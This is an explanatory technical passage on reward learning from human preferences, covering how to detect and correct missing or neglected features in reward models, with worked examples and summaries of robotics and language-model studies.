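Suppose 100 people each compare the two paths with the features (1.0, 0.9) once, and 80 choose the detour around the laptop rather than the path over it. If the features were adequate, the number choosing the detour would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 80 is six standard deviations above the mean. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in a billion tries.

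The split could also come from differences in how the paths were shown. If the detour always appeared on the left, or its film was sharper, people may have chosen it for that reason. Showing each path on the left half the time removes the position problem, because a person who always picks the left-hand film then favours neither path on average. Using the same camera and lighting for both films helps make them equally sharp.

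The test works for any weights and any form of reward. It doesn't require the Bradley–Terry rule, because every choice rule that uses only the features and treats the two options alike predicts a 50% split. The two options must have the same features, not just the same reward. With weights of 2 and 5, paths with features (1.0, 0.8) and (0.5, 1.0) both get a reward of 6, but an uneven split between them might only mean the weights are wrong.

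An even split is much weaker evidence, partly because small samples miss small preferences. With 100 people, the split must be at least 61 to 39 to be significant at the 5% level. If 60% of the population prefers the detour, the test will miss that preference slightly more than half the time. Detecting a 55% preference with 80% probability takes about 780 people.

Opposite preferences can also cancel out and produce an even split, for example when half the people like lists and half dislike them. Asking each person the same question several times would reveal this. An even split can also mean that people couldn't see the difference, as with the tilted cup filmed from overhead. A pair tests only the differences it contains, so the laptop pair can't show whether people mind a noisy motor.

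Matched pairs are easy to build for a short list of features, but two different chatbot answers will almost never have the same 4,096-number embedding, so developers can use near matches instead. If the weight vector has length 5 and two embeddings are 0.02 apart, their rewards differ by at most 0.1, and with β = 1 the most uneven split the model can predict is 52.5% to 47.5%. A split of 80 to 20 would still contradict this model, although a longer weight vector on the same features might fit it.

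### Behaviour that no weights can explain

Matched pairs require someone to guess which feature might be missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that doesn't require this guess. The robot estimates the scale β together with the weights, instead of assuming it. If a person's behaviour looks random under every possible set of weights, the robot probably lacks a feature.

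The robot assigns a probability to each combination of weights w and scale β. After seeing a demonstration x, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new probability of (w, β) ∝ P(x | w, β) × old probability of (w, β)

P(x | w, β) = e^(βw·φ(x)) / (sum of e^(βw·φ(x′)) over the possible paths x′)

Only the product of β and the weight vector w can be inferred from behaviour, so the length of w is fixed at one. The test uses 19 weight vectors, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and a sample of 1,500 paths.

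A smaller example shows why an unexplained demonstration lowers the robot's estimate of β. Suppose some set of weights gives ten possible paths rewards of 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −9. If the person demonstrates the best path, β = 1 gives this a probability of 63% and β = 0.01 gives it 10%, so the robot favours the higher value. If the person demonstrates the sixth-best path, the probability is 0.4% under β = 1 and 10% under β = 0.01, so the robot favours the lower value by a factor of 23.

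When the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot flags the demonstration. It can then ask the person what they meant or ignore it. The threshold has no natural value, so Bobu's group suggests using a few simulated demonstrations to set it.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot's model had three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from the laptop.

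| Instruction to participants | In the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some demonstrations, low β in others |
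| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct weights from all 12 together |

The first two rows show the results the researchers had hoped for. In the first row, combining all the demonstrations lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1, because two people had let the cup come too close to the laptop, but the robot still identified the right feature.

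### People protecting their clothes, read as protecting a laptop

The third row shows a serious failure. The participants were trying not to spill coffee on their clothes, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some paths from the new starting position that led away from the person's body also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop, and the test did not detect that the one feature that mattered was missing.

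Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and paid no attention to the laptop. The robot found no good explanation for the example from this group, so the test worked in that case. With all 12 demonstrations combined, avoiding the laptop remained the best explanation, but with a lower β than when people were actually avoiding it.

The test missed this misattribution because an omitted feature makes behaviour look random only to the extent that the included features can't predict it. If accuracy rose in exact proportion to the length of an answer, a model with length alone would predict choices as well as one with both features, and β would not show that a feature was missing. The test is therefore least likely to detect a missing feature when misattribution is strongest. A robot that has learned to avoid the laptop may keep coffee off people's clothes only until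 somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table.

More varied demonstrations help, since changing the starting position or the laptop's location can break the correlation. Bobu and colleagues warn that richer models make the problem worse. When a model has many features, some combination of them will fit almost any single demonstration, so the robot needs many more demonstrations to rule those combinations out.

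The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path lowered the cup immediately and then moved it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot treated their behaviour as noisy even though its model had a feature for exactly what they were trying to do.

### Judging a push by its efficiency

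Bobu's group adapted the test to physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it moves. Updating every combination of weights and β would take too long here, so the robot estimates β from how efficient the push was.

Let u be the push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. With λ for the cost of effort and k for the number of dimensions in which a person can push, the probability of the push is proportional to

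β^(k/2) × e^(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

This is largest when

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

For example, suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. Someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4, for a total force of 5. A downward push of 3 would have changed the height just as much, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (25 − 9)) = 0.06. If they instead push down with a force of 4.9 and sideways with 1, β̂ is 1. A large sideways push suggests that the person wants something the robot has no feature for.

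A second group of 12 people supplied corrections for calibrating the method. Pushes aimed at a feature in the robot's feature set had a significantly higher β̂ than pushes aimed at a missing feature. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the values of the features in the set, so a robot that treated every push as equally reliable would have learned something false from them.

A third group of 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, and the other learned less from pushes with a low β̂. The second version ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and the two did equally well when it had the feature. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the second version, but their ratings of whether the robot had done the task as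 they wanted didn't differ significantly. Ignoring a push keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing from it, but doesn't teach a robot that lacks an uprightness feature to hold a cup level.

### When the model of choice is wrong

A low β can also mean that people don't choose in the way the choice model assumes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. If small errors in the choice model could ruin the weights, adding features would be of little use.

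*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the assumed model of human choice affect rewards inferred from demonstrations. It first shows that when actions can vary continuously, for any dataset and any assumed choice model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a true reward very far from the one the learner infers.

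In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. People with θ below 0.001 generally prefer numbers near 0, but they pick numbers within a minute interval a billion times more often than the standard model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour. Suppose the interval is around 0.9 and the only observed choice falls inside it. The model infers that θ is near 1, but the choice is much more likely to have come from someone with θ near 0.

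Such a person would have to have quirks at exactly the observed actions, which is unlikely. Hong and colleagues' second result excludes these cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as a parameter rises can't become popular again as it rises further. Then

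average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour

where c is the minimum curvature, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the square, halving this error to 0.1 could require a choice model with a quarter of the divergence.

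In all the experiments, the error in the reward shrank as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour, and small errors in the choice model never caused large errors in the reward. In one experiment, simulated people on a grid chose between a nearby reward and a more distant one of unknown value, with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from the flights of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. The researchers also collected flights from ten real people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side.

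However, each experiment inferred only one number, and the true reward was always among the candidates. A missing feature is rarely a small error of this kind, since a person who steers around a laptop behaves very differently from one who ignores it. The results suggest that minor departures from the Bradley–Terry rule won't ruin a reward model, but they don't show why β is low in a particular case.

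An experimenter can test whether a missing feature explains a low β by holding that feature constant. If β is low because the robot has no laptop feature, it should rise once someone removes the laptop. If β stays low, the cause is the choice model or some other missing feature. Matched pairs also help, since they don't depend on a particular choice rule.

### How strong an omitted feature would have to be

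Sensitivity analysis assumes that a feature may be missing and calculates how important it would have to be to change a conclusion. The omitted-variable formula could do this, but it requires guesses about the omitted feature's weight and slope. Both depend on the feature's units, and features like "tone" or "political attitudes" have no obvious units.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, replace these quantities with two shares of variation. One is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted feature would explain, and the other is the share of the remaining variation in the included feature. "Remaining" means after accounting for everything already in the model. Their robustness value (RV) is the level that both shares must reach to reduce the included feature's weight to zero. To calculate it, one needs only the weight's t-value, which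 is the weight divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom (df), which are the number of observations minus the number of estimated parameters:

f = |t| / √df

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose that a linear regression of reward on length and other features gives length a weight of +0.7, with t = 5 and 400 degrees of freedom. Then f = 5/20 = 0.25, and

RV = ½(√(0.0039 + 0.25) − 0.0625) = 0.22

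An omitted feature could account for the whole weight if it explained 22% of the remaining variation in both reward and length (a correlation of about 0.47 with each). It would have to explain 35% of both to turn the weight from +0.7 into −0.5, the true value in the earlier example, but only 14% of both to make the weight statistically insignificant.

The two shares can differ. In the most extreme case, if the omitted feature explains all the remaining variation in reward, it needs to explain only 5.9% of the variation in length.

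A high t-value doesn't make a weight robust, because t grows with the number of observations. With t = 5 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 2.5%. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so a weak omitted feature may account for even a highly significant weight.

Cinelli and Hazlett apply their method to a survey of people from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks held more peaceful attitudes than others in the same village. The t-value is 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 13.9%. To judge whether an omitted feature could be that strong, they compare it with gender, which probably influenced the violence more than any other visible characteristic. An omitted feature as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes but only 1% in injuries, and would reduce the estimate from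 0.097 to about 0.08. A feature three times as strong as gender would reduce it to about 0.03, which might no longer be statistically significant.

Cinelli and Hazlett's argument depends on knowing how the attacks happened. They refuse to name a robustness value that is generally high enough, and they warn that comparing with a weak feature makes any result look safe. In a chatbot dataset, for example, comparing features that may have been omitted with the number of exclamation marks would prove very little.

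Many researchers use a simpler check: they add more features and see whether the weight moves. Oster (2019) argues in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that this is informative only if the added features resemble the missing ones, and that one must also look at how much they raise R², the share of variation explained. For example, adding the day of the week won't move a weight on length, but it won't raise R² either, so the weight's stability is uninformative. Oster's method uses the changes in the weight and in R² to bound the bias. One of its inputs compares how strongly the missing and the observed features are related to the feature of interest. Cinelli and Hazlett object that this input also depends on how strongly the missing and observed features are related to the outcome. It can equal one, which seems to mean equal strength, even when the missing feature has half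 the observed feature's influence on both the feature of interest and the outcome.

Much of this does not apply outside linear regression. In a logit model, misattribution and shrinkage can cancel out, so a weight that stays the same when the analyst adds a feature proves little. Cinelli and Hazlett leave extending the robustness value to nonlinear models for future work.

An analyst can still run a linear regression with the choice as the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The robustness value is then valid, but it applies to the average change in the probability of being chosen, not to a weight in the reward. A neural network has no single weight for length, but a general formula proved by Chernozhukov and colleagues can bound the bias in an average effect. None of these calculations can show whether an omitted feature exists.

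### Naming the features that predict choices

Another approach is to search the preference data for features that nobody listed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few features at a time.

The method first embeds both answers in a pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. An autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four features active for a typical pair. A language model then looks at five pairs where a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each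 feature affects people's choices, holding length constant.

The table shows ROC-AUC scores for these features, the full embeddings, and a reward model trained on the same data. A score of 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the named features' improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | Named features | Embeddings | Reward model | Share of the improvement |
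|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the named features capture 67% of the reward model's improvement and 84% of the embeddings' improvement. The features do poorly on HH-RLHF, probably in part because they ignore the prompt. Letting the answer embeddings interact with the prompt raised the embeddings' score on that dataset from 0.647 to 0.674. This fits the earlier example of refusals, whose value depends on the request.

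The first part of the method doesn't use people's choices, so developers can run it before paying anyone to choose between answers. It shows which preferences a dataset could measure. For example, if both answers in every pair took the same view of religion, no number of raters could reveal a preference about it. In PRISM, the answers come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differ more in content.

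The second part can reveal preferences that developers didn't know they were teaching. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. To test how this affects a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, compared with 8.9% with the original labels and 25% for random guessing. It did about as well as before on everything else.

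A named feature may still stand in for something else. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the pairs, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The missing feature is therefore relevance. A reward model trained on these data might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices.

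Annotators' explanations offer some support. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of the written explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair. However, 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random, so many of the matches may be coincidences.

The method also can't find features that the embeddings don't contain. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. So in the accuracy–length example, the method would probably miss accuracy and might pick out an aspect of style that tends to accompany it.

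To test an existing reward model, developers could add the named features to a regression that predicts people's choices from the model's score. If a feature still helps predict the choices, the model has missed it or given it the wrong weight. Developers could also examine the features inside the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model and has a language model describe the autoencoder's features, one of which responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Comparing these features with the ones that predict people's choices could show which ones the reward model lacks.

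### How predictable the raters are

A reward model that predicts 70% of choices may be missing important features, or raters may disagree too much for any model to do better. Measuring how often raters agree helps distinguish these cases, though less precisely than one might expect.

For a given pair of answers, let d be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other. Two raters picked at random agree with probability (1 + d²)/2. The best possible prediction is the more popular answer, which matches a randomly picked rater's preference with probability (1 + d)/2.

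Suppose two randomly chosen raters agree 70% of the time. If every pair splits raters about 82% to 18%, a perfect model would predict a rater's choice 82% of the time. But the same agreement rate arises when raters are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then a perfect model would be right only 70% of the time. So when agreement is 70%, the highest achievable accuracy is between 70% and 82%. Collecting many ratings of the same pairs would show where in that range it falls.

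A model well below the ceiling lacks a feature, an interaction between features, or enough data to learn to use a feature it already has. A test based on the variance of the estimates can help identify the cause. In Movva's study, replacing a three-billion-parameter reward model with an eight-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on Community Alignment from 68.6% to 68.7%. Both models may have reached the ceiling, or they may have lacked the same features, and one can't tell which without the agreement rate.

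Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove that the features are adequate, since a correlated feature may predict choices just as well as the one people care about. Raters may also agree because they all make the same mistake. The ceiling applies only to models that don't know who the rater is, so a model with separate weights for each rater could exceed it.

### Comparing with what people do elsewhere

Developers can avoid some of these problems by comparing the weights with behaviour in a different setting. Market researchers, for example, check conjoint estimates against actual purchases. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2010) note that the two often disagree markedly. They combined conjoint and purchase data on minivans, using buyers' characteristics to link the two groups of people. The combined model predicted other purchases better than the conjoint data alone.

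Comparisons between weights estimated from a survey and weights estimated from purchases should use ratios, because the overall scale of the weights may differ between the two. If the ratios differ, the survey may have left out an attribute that buyers noticed at the dealer's. But purchase data omit features too. Expensive cars tend to be better in ways the records don't show, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. A disagreement therefore shows that at least one set of weights doesn't carry over, but not which one. Agreement is more convincing when the survey and the purchase data are unlikely to omit the same features.

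For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a purchase is an outcome that doesn't depend on the rater's impression, such as whether the code ran or the repair worked. Developers should measure this outcome on answers the chatbot gives after training, because scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether correcting a reward model has worked. If the reward keeps rising while fewer repairs succeed, the reward model is rewarding something other than good advice.

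## How missing features are added and poorly taught ones resolved

A robot that carries coffee over a laptop may have no feature for distance to the laptop, so no weights can express its owner's preference for keeping the coffee away from it. Or it may have the feature but give it too little weight, because the owner was busy keeping the cup level during the demonstrations and let the arm pass the laptop at any distance. If the feature is missing, someone has to add it before more demonstrations can help, whereas correcting a wrong weight takes better evidence about what the owner wants.

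### Choosing which feature to add

When several features are missing, Haug and colleagues propose choosing which to add first with a greedy algorithm based on teaching risk, the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner can't observe. The teacher has a fixed set of teachable features, such as the extra sensors available for a self-driving car. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that would lower the teaching risk most, and the learner imitates the teacher again with the larger set.

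Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and the learner observes only the first feature. The teaching risk is √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. Adding the second feature would lower it to 0.48 and adding the third would lower it to 0.64, so the algorithm selects the second. Adding a sensor that measures the sum of the second and third features would lower the risk further, to (0.64 − 0.48)/√2, or about 0.11. The learner would then miss only changes in which one of these features rises exactly as much as the other falls, and these hardly affect the reward. The set of teachable features has to be limited, because a teacher who could add any combination would add the true reward itself.

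In one test, a 10-by-10 grid had a few blocks with high rewards, a few obstacles that carried penalties and many blocks worth almost nothing. Over 100 runs with learners whose limitations were set at random, the first feature the algorithm taught was usually for a high-reward block or an obstacle. On 20-by-20 grids with 70 teachable features, the algorithm clearly beat adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with every candidate feature, but that method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns.

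The greedy algorithm still requires the teacher to know the true weights, which people usually can't write down. A rough idea of them may often be enough, because if the learner observes some of the original features and the teacher can add any of the others, the algorithm picks the missing feature with the largest weight. The algorithm doesn't account for how much a feature can vary. For example, if all the robot's possible paths are equally noisy, adding a feature for noise won't change its behaviour, however much people value quiet.

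### Teaching a robot a new feature

Haug's teachable features are ones that somebody already knows how to measure. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let people teach a robot features that nobody has programmed. When a correction gives a low β, which suggests that a feature is missing, the robot asks for feature traces. To give a trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they might start directly above the laptop and move outwards.

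The feature's value should fall at every step along a trace, so every pair of points provides a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule, using feature values in place of rewards.

Training also treats the starting points of different traces as ties, and the end points likewise. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to the correction it couldn't explain, and uses it to update that weight.

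The researchers compared this method with a network that learned a reward directly from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, feature traces produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more data points. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real robot arm.

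The participants knew which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the feature behind their own corrections. Bobu and colleagues also expect that people wouldn't know how to give traces for something as abstract as comfort. Misleading correlations between positions and orientations made it hard for the network to learn from both together, so the researchers gave it only one kind of input at a time, which required someone to know roughly what the feature was about. A robot without a temperature sensor also couldn't learn to avoid hot surfaces, however many traces it was given.

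*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the method to robots that start with no features. People teach each feature separately and then demonstrate the whole task. Teaching the features first usually worked better than learning the reward directly, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

Language models can propose features much faster than people can teach them. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. Each proposed quality must then be measured. For text, the measuring is usually done by another language model, which has the same weaknesses as any rubric judge.

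Language models can also help a robot decide which of its existing inputs to use. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and masks the parts of the robot's input that are irrelevant to the instruction. In a simulation with 242 sets of preferences over five features, this method matched or beat a reward model that received the instruction as an extra input.

### Features that people demonstrated carelessly

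Keeping a cup upright, low, and away from both a laptop and a person is a lot to manage at once. If the fitted weight on laptop distance is near zero, the teacher may not care about the laptop, or may care but not have been paying attention to it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) detects neglected features from how much they vary between demonstrations. Someone watching the distance to the laptop will keep it fairly similar each time, while someone who isn't will pass at many different distances.

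The normal amount of variation differs between features. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to every subset of the features (16 subsets for four features). They record how much each feature varies across ten demonstrations when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a real demonstrator neglected a particular set of features. For example, suppose a demonstrator was equally likely beforehand to neglect laptop distance or attend to it, and the observed variation is eight times as likely if they neglected it. The probability of neglect is then 8/9, or about 89%.

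Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so a language model removes those first. It is prompted to judge what a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and to reject a feature if its importance is unclear. This avoids pointless questions, but it could remove a feature behind an unusual preference, such as not wanting coffee carried over the fruit bowl.

The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It fits the weights using a separate β for each feature. The neglected feature gets a low β in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and the other features get the reverse. Otherwise, the careless demonstrations would still count as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

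In simulation, the method recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features did. The gain depended on which feature demonstrators had neglected. The cup's height above the table needed little correction, because demonstrators who attended to the other three features kept the cup low anyway.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals and supplied the same initial demonstrations for everyone. The robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways: without comment, after showing the path it would currently take, or after naming the neglected feature. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choices, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards.

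| Request | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No comment | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current path | −0.016 |
| Robot names the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but all demonstrations get the same β values | −0.017 |

The last row shows that the gain depended on the separate β values. When the researchers applied these values to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature helped mainly because it gave the robot good reason to assume that people were attending to that feature. When the robot only showed its path, participants often misidentified what it had got wrong.

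The request was also ambiguous. When the robot named distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show how close was still safe. Participants differed more than twice as much on this feature as they did when the robot made the request without comment. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

Low variation in a feature doesn't prove that people were paying attention to it. If the laptop stood in a far corner during the real demonstrations but in many places in the simulated ones, its distance would vary little in the real ones, and the robot could wrongly infer that people were attending to it. A feature that people ignored may also vary little because it is correlated with one they were watching, and the method doesn't account for this.

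### Asking for comparisons instead

People who found a feature hard to demonstrate may find it just as hard the second time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose pairs of paths for people to compare. In standard active learning, the robot starts from what it learned from the demonstrations and asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. But careless demonstrations can leave the robot confident about a wrong weight, and it then uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

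The researchers avoid this by editing the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They summarise the beliefs as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean for each weight and a precision that measures how confident the robot is. They then change the distribution separately for each group of features.

| Features | Mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept | Kept |
| Neglected | Set to zero | Set to zero, so the belief is flat |
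| Irrelevant | Set to zero | Raised, to hold the weight near zero |

The precision for an irrelevant feature depends on how consistently a language model labels it irrelevant. If the model labels the apple irrelevant in eight out of ten tries, the precision is 0.8 times the median for the well-taught features.

These changes lead the robot to ask about weights it is uncertain of. If it is already sure of the weight on laptop distance, it can predict the person's choice between two paths that differ only in that distance, so it would learn little from the answer. If it has no information about the weight on distance to the person, it learns much more from a choice between paths that differ in that distance.

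The researchers tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. They tried every choice of one or two neglected features, which gave 20 cases. On average, the edited beliefs improved the reward by 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

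Holding only the irrelevant weights near zero gave a smaller gain, so discarding what the robot learned about neglected features also matters. But if the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it resets that feature's weight to zero and does worse until enough answers restore it.

A study with 12 people varied the starting beliefs and whether the robot told participants which feature to look at. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four combinations. Edited beliefs and explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. A simulated person gave the initial careless demonstrations. The robot always had the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test the method with a wrong diagnosis.

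Comparisons were also less physically demanding. Participants rated the demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for people who had moved the arm in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

### What people leave out when they look at one feature

Telling people to look at only one feature teaches the robot that the feature matters, but not how much it matters relative to others. For example, if people compare two paths only by their distance to the person, their answers don't show how much extra distance would justify a more tilted cup.

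In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the reward worse. The method limits the weight vector to a length of one, so if many answers in favour of keeping away from the person raise the weight on that distance to 0.9, all the other weights can have a combined length of at most √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. With two neglected features, the reward didn't get worse in this way, probably because people could still trade one off against the other.

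Explanations without edited beliefs made the final reward worse in simulation but better with real participants. This may be because the simulated people completely ignored every feature except the named one, while real people probably didn't. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features. Merker's group suggest directing attention to more features as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

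Another option is to let people compare whole paths and then ask why they chose as they did. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects reason labels with each choice and trains the reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons. Each choice still reflects the whole path, so it keeps the information about trade-offs. If people could also write their own reasons, their answers might reveal a feature that nobody had listed.

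### When the list doesn't contain the feature

Both of Merker's methods assume a list of candidate features that already includes the one people neglected. If the list has no entry for motor noise, the robot can't measure how much noise varied, name it in a request or hold it constant in a comparison. Choices that people make because of noise may then be credited to distance.

A feature on the list can also be a poor measure of what people care about. In a demonstration with a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, the robot measured its distance to the centre of the cooktop, so it could pass close to the edge of the stove and still appear to be at a safe distance.

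### Editing one property at a time

Unlisted features do less harm when the two outcomes in a comparison differ in only one property. In the accuracy–length example, a padded copy of an answer is as accurate as the original, so choices between the two by raters who know the facts reveal the true weight on length, −0.5, instead of the misleading +0.7. This works even if nobody has measured accuracy or thought of it. A perfect edit keeps every other property the same, whereas tract dummies remove only what homes in an area share.

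People's choices between edited answers reveal their preferences. Comparing these choices with a reward model's scores can show that the model gives a property the wrong weight, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but someone still has to decide which property to edit.

Edits often change more than intended. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is told to change. Its remedy, which Bharadwaj's group also used, is to rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites.

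To test this, Reber's group added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review got a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant raised the reward by two points, to −5.6, but also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the first letter made no difference. Across the dataset, double rewriting gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the error from a single rewrite grew with the number of typos.

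Reber and colleagues estimated a much smaller effect of length on leading reward models' scores when they used double rewriting than when they compared existing long and short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a correlation of 0.32 between length and reward, but this comes from existing answers, so it may overstate how much those models reward length itself.

Double rewriting works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the property being edited. Changes to length can easily break the first condition. Suppose a language model adds 300 words to an answer, including a fact worth one point of accuracy, then removes the fact when it shortens the answer again. The raters in the example would value the fact at 2 points and the extra length at −1.5, so the longer version is better by 0.5 and length appears to be worth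 about +0.17 per hundred words. The second rewrite doesn't remove this error, because the fact appears only in the long version.

### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also train the reward model on edited answers. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model improve or worsen an answer on one quality from its list, such as factuality, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. The edit may change other properties too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. They therefore also pair the two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model learns to ignore the remaining differences in style and length.

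With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, while an earlier method for making reward models more robust reached 82.5%. It also beat the standard model and the earlier method on 21 of 23 tests that alter the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. With Bradley–Terry reward models, however, it did worse than the earlier method on difficult chat questions for two of the three base models.

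These results depend on the list of qualities. No person compares the edited answers, so the language model determines the labels, and raters may disagree with them. Tie labels can also train the reward model to score two answers equally when one is better. For example, an insulting answer is worse than a polite one even if neither addresses the question. If kindness isn't on the list, the added data may weaken a preference for it that the original comparisons contained.

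Researchers have started to screen edits before using them. *DynaCF* (2026) normally requires an edited answer to share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, and is stricter for maths and code. In structured subjects like these, the edit must also keep every number, and the method shortens an answer only if it was much longer than the rejected one. These checks catch careless rewriting, but changing "safe for children" to "unsafe for children" would pass the overlap test.

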